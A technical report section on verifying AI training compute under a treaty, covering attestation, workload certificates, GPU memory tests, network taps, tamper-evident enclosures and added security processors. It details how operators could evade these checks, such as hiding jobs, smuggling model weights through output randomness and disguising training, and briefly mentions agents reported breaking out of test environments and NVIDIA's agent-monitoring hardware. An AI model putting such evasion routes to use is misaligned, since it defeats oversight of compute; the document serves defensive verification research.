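### Sharing or replacing the keys

One proposal is to have more than one party certify each chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared data-centre designs, has a specification that lets separate "PKI owners" (organisations that run certificate systems) each certify a device's identity. The two governments could each sign a certificate for every chip they had examined, and a verifier would accept only chips with both certificates.

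NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor supports something like this, with room for customers' certificates beside its own, according to *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But NVIDIA (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anyone else for its external root-of-trust chips.

Double certification would stop a vendor from passing off nonexistent GPUs as real. It wouldn't help against a copied key, because both certificates would be genuine. To prevent copying, the chip has to create its own key in a way that nobody else can observe.

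A physically unclonable function derives a chip's key from tiny accidental differences between chips. The chip measures them at power-on, for example by recording whether each of its memory cells starts as 0 or 1, and computes the same key each time. The factory never installs a key that it could copy. Gloria Z's suggestion that this could remove the need to trust whoever supplies the key seems too optimistic, since a dishonest designer could add a hidden way to read the key out, and someone still has to certify that the key belongs to a real chip. Unclonable functions would have to be combined with inspection and double certification.

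Firmware signing could be shared too. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's signing key and giving the authority to approve firmware to a chosen verifier. If approval required both governments, neither could add a back door on its own. But every security patch would also need both approvals, and servers would stay exposed to a known flaw until then.

### Is auditability the deepest problem?

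Gloria Z thinks that years of testing can reduce the number of bugs, but that an outsider who can't examine the chip has only moved their trust from the operator to the vendor. If an auditor inspects the factory, the outsider has to trust the auditor instead. This argument is strong for attestation because a vendor's forged report looks exactly like a real one.

Baker and colleagues show why a treaty might not need full trust in the chip. Attestation belongs to one of six largely independent layers of verification in their proposal. The others are devices that record network traffic, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If four independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time:

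(1 − 0.5)⁴ = 0.0625

The layers would be less independent if one government controlled the vendor, the building and the staff. But the verifier can get its sensors from a supplier it trusts, so a vendor that forges reports doesn't automatically also control the power readings. The sensors are also far simpler than a GPU, which makes them easier for both sides to inspect.

For a treaty in the next few years, layering is the more practical approach, because no government could fully audit today's AI chips in that time. But layering solves only part of the auditability problem, because the prover must still be sure the verifier's devices aren't spying, and the verifier needs secure computers to analyse the results. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to cheating until researchers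 make substantial progress.

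## Can attestation show that nothing else was run?

Attestation alone can't show that nothing else was run, even if both sides trusted every chip vendor. An attestation report is evidence about one protected workload. It can support a positive claim, such as "this evaluation ran on this model", because the operator wants to prove the claim and will produce the report. A negative claim, such as "no large training run took place", is much harder to support, because an operator who breaks a rule against such runs won't produce a report about them.

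The operator can hide work in at least three ways. It can start a second virtual machine running other software, which the approved software can't detect because the TEE isolates the two from each other. The operator can also take a GPU out of confidential mode, run an ordinary job and switch the mode back on before the next check. Or it can run a job in an approved environment and leave it out of the declaration.

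The verifier wants completeness, meaning that the declarations account for all significant computing on the declared chips. Gloria Z treats completeness as an upper limit on undeclared computing, which is sensible because no verifier will ever account for every operation.

### Positive claims already have prototypes

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a tool that ties a fine-tuned model to the code and data that produced it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, built it with the company Mithril Security. AICert relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component in most servers that records measurements but doesn't encrypt the workload. According to Mithril Security, AICert hashes the base model and other inputs into one TPM register and the finished weights into another, then requests a signed copy of both.

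AICert worked with GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but only for fine-tuning on public data, and no third party had audited it. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* adds that users still have to trust AICert's own software and the cloud provider, which supplies a virtual TPM.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs evaluations in a TEE. The model and the test stay secret, as in the pilots described earlier, and the TEE publishes the score with a signed statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave with four CPU cores and no GPU.

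The compressed model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, against 58.9% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on the GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a CPU without one and $0.12 on the GPU. Using a CPU instead of a GPU therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2. A confidential GPU would avoid the first of these increases.

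*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an H100 attached to a TDX virtual machine to attest training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. The system also handles training data too large for protected memory. The TEE hashes each record as it reads it from an ordinary disk, then combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order, so the result is the same however the training program shuffles the data. The threat model excludes physical attacks, including interposers and swapped GPUs.

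So the technology for positive claims mostly exists, though companies have been slow to offer it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement for it within two to three years. None of the four vendors it surveyed (Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI) offered it through their APIs at the time. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also considers treaties, rates workload attestation on AI chips as still needing research.

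### How much 1% can hide

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator secretly diverts 1% of them:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z chose 10²⁴ operations because it is the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty. She calls the calculation rough. GPUs never run at full speed during training, and at 40% of full speed, reaching the threshold would take 289 days. But a government with ten such data centres could divert 1% of each, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may let separate sites train one model together.

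Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could argue that it ran nothing else. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and together they work out whether enough unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, 10²⁴ operations take 10⁹ GPU-seconds, or about 278,000 GPU-hours. The cluster provides 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, so the verifier would have to account for 99.7% of them to rule out a run of that size.

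Ordinary downtime could use up much of that margin. At the failure rate assumed earlier, the cluster loses 500 GPUs a year, and each failure interrupts a server with eight GPUs. If every repair takes a day, that is

500 × 8 × 24 = 96,000 GPU-hours

or about a third of what a violation needs. The verifier would want evidence that those servers were really idle.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that the chips themselves keep the register, in the form of signed workload certificates. This requires system software that secure boot always loads, and that nobody can switch off without leaving a trace. A job would go through these steps:

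1. The prover loads the job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The system software compares this declaration with the code and data it observes.
3. It checks the job against the rules, or signs a log that the verifier can test later inside a TEE.
4. It issues a certificate and adds one to a count that the prover can't lower.

Step 2 is an open research problem because the prover can disguise its work. For example, it could send the weights of a forbidden model out of the cluster encoded in harmless-looking output. The software therefore has to examine activity inside the cluster, such as whether data move between the GPUs in the pattern typical of training.

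The count in step 4 reveals missing entries. If a chip reports 5,212 certificates and the prover hands over 5,211, one is missing. The verifier's request for the count includes a nonce. To show which certificate is missing, and to stop the prover from rewriting old ones, each certificate could include its number and a hash of the one before:

*c*ₙ = Sign( *n*, *h*(*c*ₙ₋₁), *h*(job), GPU-hours )

The verifier can also check that the GPU-hours in the certificates add up to the cluster's known total. Baker and colleagues note that the clock has to be reliable too, since an operator could run a chip faster than its rated speed and get more work out of each hour. They also suggest licensing, where a chip loses some of its functions unless the verifier confirms receiving the latest certificates.

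A prover could still connect compliant chips to others that don't keep records. To prevent this, compliant chips could require proof that any chip they connect to runs the same software, much like the roster of servers described earlier.

Current chips have only some of the features needed to show that nothing else was run. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed logging, and that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's usage counters.

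| What certificates need | On the H100 | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key in the chip | Yes | Already there, if the verifier trusts NVIDIA |
| Secure boot | Yes, for NVIDIA's firmware | Already there |
| A protected mode that the operator can't switch off | No | New firmware |
| Software that records every job | No | New firmware, which NVIDIA would have to sign |
| A count that the operator can't reset | No | New firmware if the chip has suitable spare storage, otherwise new silicon |
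| A counter of time spent without approved firmware | No | New silicon |
| A way to recognise disguised models and data | No | Research |

Removing the off switch with a firmware update would not be simple. Baker and colleagues note that vendors have tried to make secure boot permanent this way before, and attackers found flaws to exploit. The update would also have to prevent the operator from reinstalling the old version.

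### Could today's chips come close?

Attestation might be able to show that nothing else was run if the verifier can rely on an unbroken session instead of a permanent count. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the system software a password at start-up, which it keeps only in memory and returns on request. Restarting the machine erases the password.

On NVIDIA's chips, this could also provide evidence about the GPU, because a GPU in confidential mode needs a reset before it can serve another virtual machine. If the approved software still has the password and can still get the GPU's report over the original session, the GPU has probably served no other virtual machine in the meantime. Nobody seems to have tested this on a cluster.

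Honest restarts would leave gaps, because the verifier can't tell what happened between the last successful check and the new start. If each server restarts once a month and the verifier checks every hour, the gaps could add up to

10,000 × 12 × 1 hour = 120,000 GPU-hours a year

on top of the time spent on repairs. Checking every five minutes would cut this to 10,000.

The method has two larger weaknesses. It shows that the GPU stayed with the approved software, but if that software runs training code the prover wrote, the prover could still disguise other work in that code. It also fails against an operator with a stolen Intel key, who could imitate the approved software and receive the password. So it might be good enough for an audit where an independent cloud provider guards the machines, but a treaty verifier would also need to protect the servers physically.

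### Usage counters and secrecy

Comparing the declared work with each GPU's performance counters would be simpler, but NVIDIA turns the counters off in confidential mode because they can leak secrets.

The two aims conflict less if the counts are coarse. An attacker trying to recover a key needs readings over very short intervals, while a verifier could manage with one signed total per hour. Even hourly totals would reveal how busy a company's service is, so the company might insist that only software in a TEE sees them and reports whether they match. The H100's current counters can't support this because the host can tamper with them.

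### Testing what is in a GPU's memory

Some tests don't require a trustworthy GPU or host. Monfared and colleagues fill most of a GPU's memory with random data, then send a nonce at an unpredictable time. The GPU has to return a hash that depends on the nonce and the data. If the operator has moved the data to the CPU's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link, and the answer arrives late.

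On an H100 with 60 GB of random data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. When a 72-billion-parameter model ran on the same GPU, part of the data no longer fit, and the delay revealed this. The test hardly slowed other work because it ran only occasionally. The experiments did not measure how often the test would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one.

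The test limits hidden work less than it might seem to. On an 80 GB card, it leaves 20 GB free. The 100 GPUs from the 1% example would have 2 TB free between them, and at 16 bytes per parameter that could hold the training state of a model with

2 TB / 16 bytes = 125 billion parameters

though the run would also need room for intermediate results. A verifier could fill more of the memory, but only on idle GPUs.

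For GPUs doing declared work, Gloria Z suggests using the model's own weights as the test data. A fast, correct answer would show that the declared model is loaded. The verifier would need a protected copy of the weights to check the answer, and the result wouldn't rule out a second job in the remaining memory. The operator could also use another GPU of the same type to answer. Monfared and colleagues can tell GPU types apart by tiny differences in their arithmetic, but they can't tell apart two GPUs of the same type.

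### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can also check the register by repeating some of the work in it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that does this without requiring a TEE on the GPUs. AFTUNE splits a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. During training, the provider commits to hashes of the data that pass between blocks. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks at random, and a TEE on a CPU recomputes them and compares the results.

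The odds of detection follow the same math as inspecting a sample of chips. If a provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 1% of all blocks gives about a 65% chance of detection. Small changes are harder to catch. If the provider tampers with 10% of the parameters in a single step, the customer has to check half of all blocks for a 50 to 75% chance of detection.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 16 GB of TEE memory. Training took 11 to 36% longer, and each block took between 21 seconds and two minutes to check. For every 2,048 training examples, the provider had to store 131 to 304 GB of records. At around 200 GB per 2,048 examples, a million examples would need about 100 TB, so storage would be a serious problem for a frontier training run.

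The comparison must also allow for rounding differences between the GPU and the CPU. For inference in the common bfloat16 number format, these differences were large enough for an attacker to hide harmful changes among them. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 32-bit numbers, which would slow the service.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) replaces the TEE with cryptographic proofs for a random sample of a model's layers, and scales to models with 70 billion parameters. This removes the need to trust a CPU vendor but requires a lot of memory. The first attempt to load the 70-billion-parameter model failed on a machine with 503 GB of memory.

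Re-running samples of a job helps with compute accounting because it exposes overstated compute use. An operator might declare 100 GPU-hours for a job that took 90 and use the other ten for something else. If the verifier repeats part of the job on similar hardware, it can estimate how many GPU-hours the whole job should have taken. The operator could respond by declaring deliberately slow code while running a faster version, so the verifier also has to judge how efficient the code ought to be.

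However, sampling from the prover's register can't reveal missing entries, only false ones. To find missing work, the verifier has to sample from a record that the prover doesn't write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current a GPU draws to look for training hidden among declared inference. Neither kind of record replaces re-running samples. As *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes, a power meter can't confirm by itself that the declared work ran.

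## Can existing chips be secured by adding hardware around them?

Adding hardware around existing chips can secure them to some extent. Separate devices can guard a server against physical attack and check its activity from outside, so nobody has to rely entirely on the AI chip. Most of those designed for AI servers are still proposals or early prototypes.

| Added hardware | Weakness it addresses | State of development in 2026 |
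|---|---|---|
| Sealed enclosure and cameras | Interposers and swapped parts | Sealed servers on sale; enclosures for AI hardware in development |
| Network taps | Undeclared work spread over several servers | Ordinary taps on sale; designs for AI clusters on paper |
| Power and other sensors | Undeclared use of the chips | Early prototype |
| Added security processor (FlexHEG) | Distrust of the AI chip and its maker | Developers report prototypes |
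| Small trusted cluster | Leaks while the verifier analyses the evidence | Proposal |

A GPU is hard to audit because it is very complex and its maker keeps much of the design secret. A separate device that only copies its traffic or measures its power can be small, slow and open to inspection by both sides. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, because their regular structure may make hidden additions easier to spot. It also suggests running each check on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result.

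However, a device outside the chip can measure only the data and electricity going in and out, so it gives only indirect evidence of what the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues therefore think such devices suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Enclosures and cameras

The interposer attacks of 2025 all required someone to open a server. A tamper-evident enclosure shows the next inspector that the server was opened, while a tamper-responsive one reacts immediately. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) responds by wiping all secrets, including the key that signs the chip's attestations.

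Existing GPUs have their keys burned into fuses, so a retrofitted enclosure would have a hard time wiping them. It could instead destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it, which is one option Petrie and Aarne list. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past activity, as long as nobody could tamper with many machines unnoticed.

One way to detect a breach is to embed a conducting mesh in the walls of the case around the chip and measure the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another method. A transmitter sends a radio signal through the inside of the case, a receiver compares the result with a stored "fingerprint", and a large difference triggers an alarm.

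A server's moving fans can disturb the radio signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that adding a surface that changes how the radio waves travel makes detection more sensitive and robust. But Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, who reviewed attacks on circuit boards, criticize research on tamper detection for rarely discussing implementation errors or the security of the whole system.

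Sealed servers already exist, and HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes one certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the top level of an American standard for security hardware. Eight-GPU servers are harder to seal because eight B200s can give off 9.6 kilowatts of heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest cooling them with air that passes through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool, or with a liquid heat exchanger that carries heat through the enclosure wall. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job notice by jonathan h.

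Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Cameras would make the enclosures harder to defeat. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, which inspectors would check on site. An attacker now needs only a few minutes with an open server. With these protections, the attacker would also have to get through the enclosure and deceive the camera for every server.

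### Network taps

A tap copies the data passing through a cable. In Baker and colleagues' outline, taps record random samples of the traffic, and the verifier later checks whether the samples fit the declared work. Sampling is necessary because a link carrying 100 GB per second would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. Keeping just 0.01% of that traffic would still produce 864 GB a day. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

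#### Can taps read NVLink?

Adding hardware around the chips probably wouldn't secure them on existing servers. Baker and colleagues say this would require replacing or modifying NVIDIA's proprietary links, which carry data at around a terabyte per second. A tap on these links would record plaintext on Hopper, but only ciphertext on Blackwell in confidential mode.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways around the encryption. The prover could disclose the keys, but only to chips it oversees, or it could keep confidential mode off except during occasional tests. Disclosing the keys may be impossible with NVIDIA's hardware, since the company hasn't published which components hold them. Keeping confidential mode off would give up the TEE's protection most of the time.

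Traffic between servers is easier. Software in the virtual machine encrypts it, so the same software could save the keys and later release them for sampled traffic.

Missing the NVLink traffic inside an eight-GPU server may not matter much for large training runs. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU and 40% of full speed, one server would need almost ten years to reach the 10²⁴-operation threshold used earlier:

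10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ seconds

The operator would have to connect several servers to finish sooner, and the taps could record the traffic between them. A 72-GPU rack is a bigger problem because, at the same speed per GPU, it would need only about 400 days, and newer GPUs are faster.

#### Recording everything that leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway at the edge of the cluster, which would work as follows:

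1. The gateway overwrites details that could hide a message, such as unused fields and the exact timing of packets. Where it needs random values, both sides contribute to them, so neither controls the result.
2. It computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.
4. The prover stores the traffic. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

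The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, because each side can check the other's equipment. Stock exchanges already use similar taps, but the gateway so far exists only as a design and a slow software simulation.

The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but doesn't prevent the work. The prover could also hide data in the small random variations of a model's answers, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token. If each GPU in the 10,000-GPU cluster considered earlier produced 2,000 tokens per second, that would be

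10,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in about 46 days. Making the model's answers exactly reproducible would close most of this gap. The verifier also has to be sure that the cluster has no other connection to the outside.

#### Limiting the traffic

The parties could restrict the traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers to users but not the gradients of a large training run.

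Suppose the bandwidth limit is 10 MB per second. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second and four bytes per token, the answers need about 1 MB per second. Sending the 82 GB of gradients in the earlier 41-billion-parameter example would take 2.3 hours per training step. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would be enough, and that the verifier wouldn't need to see any code.

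The limit doesn't stop the 128 chips from training a model by themselves. At 40% of full speed they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 226 days, so the parties would need smaller groups or additional checks.

### Power and other sensors

Sensors can measure a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They are simple, and the operator can't easily falsify a power reading without altering the hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power at high resolution.

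A verifier could use sensors to count the hours in which the GPUs were busy, then check whether the declared work explains them:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the work achieves, and Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1% to about 90%. Suppose the verifier believes 40% is the best possible, but the operator has secretly reached 50%. The declared work then takes a fifth less time than the verifier expects. Over a year, this would leave the 10,000-GPU cluster with about 17.5 million spare GPU-hours, over 60 times what a 10²⁴-operation run needs at peak speed.

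The verifier can narrow this gap by tracking how power draw changes over time, since different kinds of work produce different patterns. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a state trying to disguise its work, but think it could be feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples.

### An added security processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, combine an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks what the AI chip does. For example, the guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run and sign a statement that the run stayed under a limit, without revealing the model.

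Petrie and Aarne discuss several places to add the processor to an existing server:

- **Beside the chip**, where it measures things like power from outside.
- **In a spare PCIe slot**, where it could read the GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode currently blocks such reads, and a sophisticated operator might be able to fake them.
- **In place of the network card**, where data to and from other servers have to pass through it.

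The network card looks most promising for large training runs, because network traffic must pass through it and the verifier needn't trust the GPU's internals. But it can't monitor NVLink traffic inside the server, and a replacement card would have to match the speed of modern cards, up to 800 gigabits per second.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one FlexHEG design could be ready to retrofit after less than two years of design and testing. A team profiled on PL Network says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that can enforce policies, but doesn't say whether the prototypes work with large GPU servers.

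### NVIDIA's hardware for supervising AI agents

NVIDIA (2026) launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, after AI companies reported that agents had broken out of test environments. The platform includes Sentry, security software that runs on the BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors. In October, NVIDIA (2026) said that Sentry controls an agent's only path to its model, can block requests that break the rules, and keeps tamper-evident records that the host can't alter.

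This is close to Petrie and Aarne's idea of a security processor in the network card. A verifier who trusted NVIDIA could use the records as evidence of what a company's agents had asked a model to do. The records would be less useful for checking training, because Sentry inspects requests between agents and models rather than the gradients that GPUs exchange.

Sentry also doesn't reduce dependence on the vendor, since NVIDIA supplies both the card and the software. The reference design uses NVIDIA's new Vera CPUs, which existing Hopper and Blackwell servers don't have. NVIDIA designed Sentry for companies that want to supervise their own agents, so the operator sets the rules. To use Sentry for verification, a verifier would need its own signing keys, a say in the rules and access to the records.

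### A small trusted cluster

Samples of traffic, model weights and training data are secret, so the verifier can't simply take them home. Baker and colleagues propose analysing them in a small cluster that both sides guard:

- The verifier supplies the computers, operates them and secures the room they are in.
- The prover controls the area around that room, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, possibly with a metal cage.
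- Both agree on how much information may come out.

Walls and guards protect the cluster in place of the encryption a TEE would use. The cluster can re-run samples of the declared work. Because the cluster is small, the verifier can buy its CPUs and network equipment from suppliers it trusts, even if it has to use the same type of GPU as the prover.

### Combining the devices with a TEE

Suppose a verifier wants to check one of the eight-GPU Hopper servers in the 10,000-GPU cluster. The parties could proceed as follows:

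1. Inspectors open the server, check the memory slots for interposers, reset the CPU's identity and sign the new one. They seal the server in an enclosure and point a camera at it.
2. The server starts the agreed software in a confidential virtual machine. The verifier checks the CPU and GPU reports.
3. The agreed software logs every job. It also saves the keys for the traffic between servers.
4. A tap records samples of the encrypted traffic, and a meter records the power draw.
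5. The verifier picks some samples. The software releases their keys to the trusted cluster, which decrypts the traffic and re-runs parts of the logged jobs.

| What the operator tries | What the TEE reveals | What the added devices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches an interposer to steal the CPU's key | Nothing | A broken seal, or someone on camera |
| Turns confidential mode off for a night to run another job | A gap in the session | Power use and traffic during the gap |
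| Disguises training as ordinary use of a model | Possibly nothing | Traffic that doesn't match the logged jobs |
| Replaces the agreed software | A changed measurement | Possibly nothing |
| Exchanges undeclared data over NVLink | An entry in the software's log | Little except power use |

The enclosure protects the keys that make the reports believable, and the reports cover activity inside the server that the tap can't record. The combination is weakest if the operator finds a software flaw that exposes the CPU's key without opening the server. The operator could then forge the log, but a large training run would still produce traffic between servers. A forbidden model that fits on one server would be harder to catch, because answering questions requires little traffic.

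### Cost, espionage, sabotage and maintenance

**Cost.** Monitoring every data-centre AI chip could require millions of devices. Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1 to 2% acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support. These percentages are targets, and nobody knows yet what the devices would cost. At $30,000 per GPU, a 5% increase would be $12,000 per server, or $15 million for the cluster's 1,250 servers. Replacing all its GPUs would cost $300 million and take much longer. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

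A monitoring device could contain a hidden transmitter that spies on the prover. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, and that the prover oversee production, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The prover can also keep the devices off the internet. Inspectors could spy too, so in arms control the host's representatives have long accompanied them everywhere.

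A device that can shut down a GPU creates a risk of sabotage, because a rival government could use it to disable a whole data centre. Passive taps and tamper-evident seals can't shut down chips, so verification alone doesn't require this risk. If the parties also want automatic enforcement, they could require approval from several governments before a device blocks any work. That wouldn't protect chips from a false alarm in an enclosure designed to destroy them when it detects tampering.

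**Maintenance.** At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of a server's eight GPUs fails within a year is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

so technicians would have to open about 420 of the 1,250 servers every year, or eight a week. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips, but an eight-GPU server has no room for a ninth. The more realistic option is to keep inspectors nearby, who would supervise each repair, check the server for interposers and seal it again.

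## What would new chips fix, and how long would they take?

New AI chips would fix only some of the known weaknesses. Software and firmware updates can deal with several others, and the most damaging one, the weak encryption of CPU memory, requires a new CPU rather than a new AI chip. A verifier would want new AI chips mainly for signing keys that the vendor can't copy and usage records that the operator can't switch off or reset. Estimates of how long such chips would take range from two years to almost eight, including the time needed to replace older ones.

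### Sorting the weaknesses

| Weakness | Smallest change that would fix it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation reports not tied to the connection | Software | Programs can attest after the handshake |
| Inputs that the measurement misses | Software | Developers can measure or reject them |
| Bugs in the CPU's isolation firmware | CPU firmware | Vendors can patch the code |
| Readable details around GPU commands | Driver and GPU firmware | NVIDIA can update the code at both ends |
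| GPU report that doesn't identify the virtual machine | Probably GPU firmware | The GPU already has a session with the virtual machine and signs its own reports |
| CPU memory encryption that reveals repeats and accepts old data | New CPU | No update can alter the encryption engine |
| Theft of the secret from which a CPU derives its keys | New CPU | No update can replace the secret |
| Slow protected transfers between servers | New network card, sometimes a new CPU or GPU | Every chip on the path has to support trusted I/O |
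| Unencrypted NVLink on Hopper | New AI chip | Fast encryption needs circuits in the link, which Blackwell has |
| Unencrypted GPU memory | New AI chip | The encryption circuits have to sit between the processor and its memory |
| GPU signing key that the vendor could have copied | New AI chip | NVIDIA installs the key during manufacture |
| Confidential mode that the operator can switch off | Firmware for a partial fix, new AI chip for a strong one | Nobody can update the chip's read-only start-up code |
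| Usage counts that the operator can reset | New AI chip, unless current ones have suitable spare storage | The count has to survive a restart |

Only the vendors can make the firmware changes, because secure boot rejects firmware without their signature. A treaty would therefore need NVIDIA's cooperation even to improve existing chips.

New CPUs don't always require new GPUs. In an eight-GPU server with Intel or AMD processors, the CPUs and GPUs are on separate boards, so the operator could replace the CPUs and keep the GPUs. In Grace-based racks, CPUs and GPUs share a board, which makes this much less practical.

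No change of hardware would prevent a prover from disguising forbidden training as permitted work, or a vendor from hiding a back door in a new design.

### Memory that detects old data

Current server CPUs encrypt equal data at the same address in the same way every time. A redesigned CPU would add a counter *n*, which goes up with every write, and an authentication tag *T*:

*C* = E( *K*, address, *n*, *M* )

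*T* = MAC( *K*, address, *n*, *C* )

A MAC (message authentication code) is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. Because *n* keeps changing, identical data no longer look the same. If an attacker puts an old block back, its tag doesn't match the current counter. This property is called freshness.

The attacker could also put the old counter and tag back, so the counters need protection too. The usual solution is a tree of counters. Eight counters fill a 64-byte block, a counter one level up protects that block, and so on up to a single counter inside the processor, where the attacker can't reach it. A tree for 1 TB of memory has about 12 levels. In the traditional design that Wang and colleagues describe, each 8-byte counter comes with an 8-byte tag. This doubles the extra data for 1 TB from the 125 GB calculated earlier to 250 GB, not counting the upper levels of the tree.

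An AI chip couldn't simply copy this design, because it reads memory in blocks of kilobytes or megabytes. At the CPU's block size, each megabyte would need more than 15,000 counters and tags. Using one counter and one tag per megabyte would cut the extra data on an 80 GB GPU from 20 GB to about 1.3 MB, which could fit on the chip. But the chip would then have to recompute the tag for the whole megabyte whenever a program changed a few bytes. Research designs for GPUs therefore mix block sizes. Model weights suit large blocks because an inference program writes them once and then only reads them.

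Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of the computing cost. They assume that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations, so for all the H100's memory traffic the share of its computing capacity would be

(3 × 10¹² bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 11%

compared with about 3% for NVLink. Dedicated circuits could lower both figures, but the estimate leaves out the counters and the tree.

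Poor coordination between the AI chip and the CPU could add far more overhead. Wang and colleagues simulated an AI chip and a CPU that protect memory in blocks of different sizes and have to convert between them. For language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, the overhead was 48 to 73% before the first token and 40 to 45% after it. The simulated AI chip was not a GPU, so the exact figures may not apply to GPUs, but they are a good reason to design both chips' memory protection together.

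Encrypting the GPU's memory is also less urgent than fixing the CPU's memory encryption. Wang and colleagues rate the physical threat to memory inside the GPU's package as minimal, and even a state would have little reason to attack that memory while CPU keys are so easy to steal.

### Tying the GPU's report to one virtual machine

To show that a GPU is working for a particular virtual machine, both chips could sign a hash of the session between them:

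GPU report = Sign( nonce, *h*(session), firmware measurements )

CPU report = Sign( nonce, *h*(session), software measurements )

If the two hashes match, the GPU and the virtual machine share a session. The CPU's report already has room for data that the virtual machine chooses, so only the GPU's report would need a new field.

An operator with a stolen CPU key could still connect its own GPU to a fake virtual machine and sign a matching CPU report, so the change would help much more if paired with a better CPU.

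### A separate security module

On the H100, the processor that negotiates the session keys also manages the rest of the GPU, so a bug in its management code could expose the keys. A separate module would handle only keys, start-up checks and signatures.

Petrie and Aarne write that spreading such functions throughout the chip makes them harder for an attacker to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest dedicated blocks whose design the vendor can publish. Building the module into the main chip also prevents a dishonest supplier from diverting some chips before the module is added, because the factory makes both from the same masks (the stencils for a chip's circuits).

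Security can also make chips slower, and a hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to accept this.

### Secure boot and logs that the operator can't switch off

The setting for the H100's confidential mode can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, according to NVIDIA patents that Gu and colleagues studied. NVIDIA could release firmware that ignores the setting and always starts the GPU in confidential mode. The operator would then try to install different firmware.

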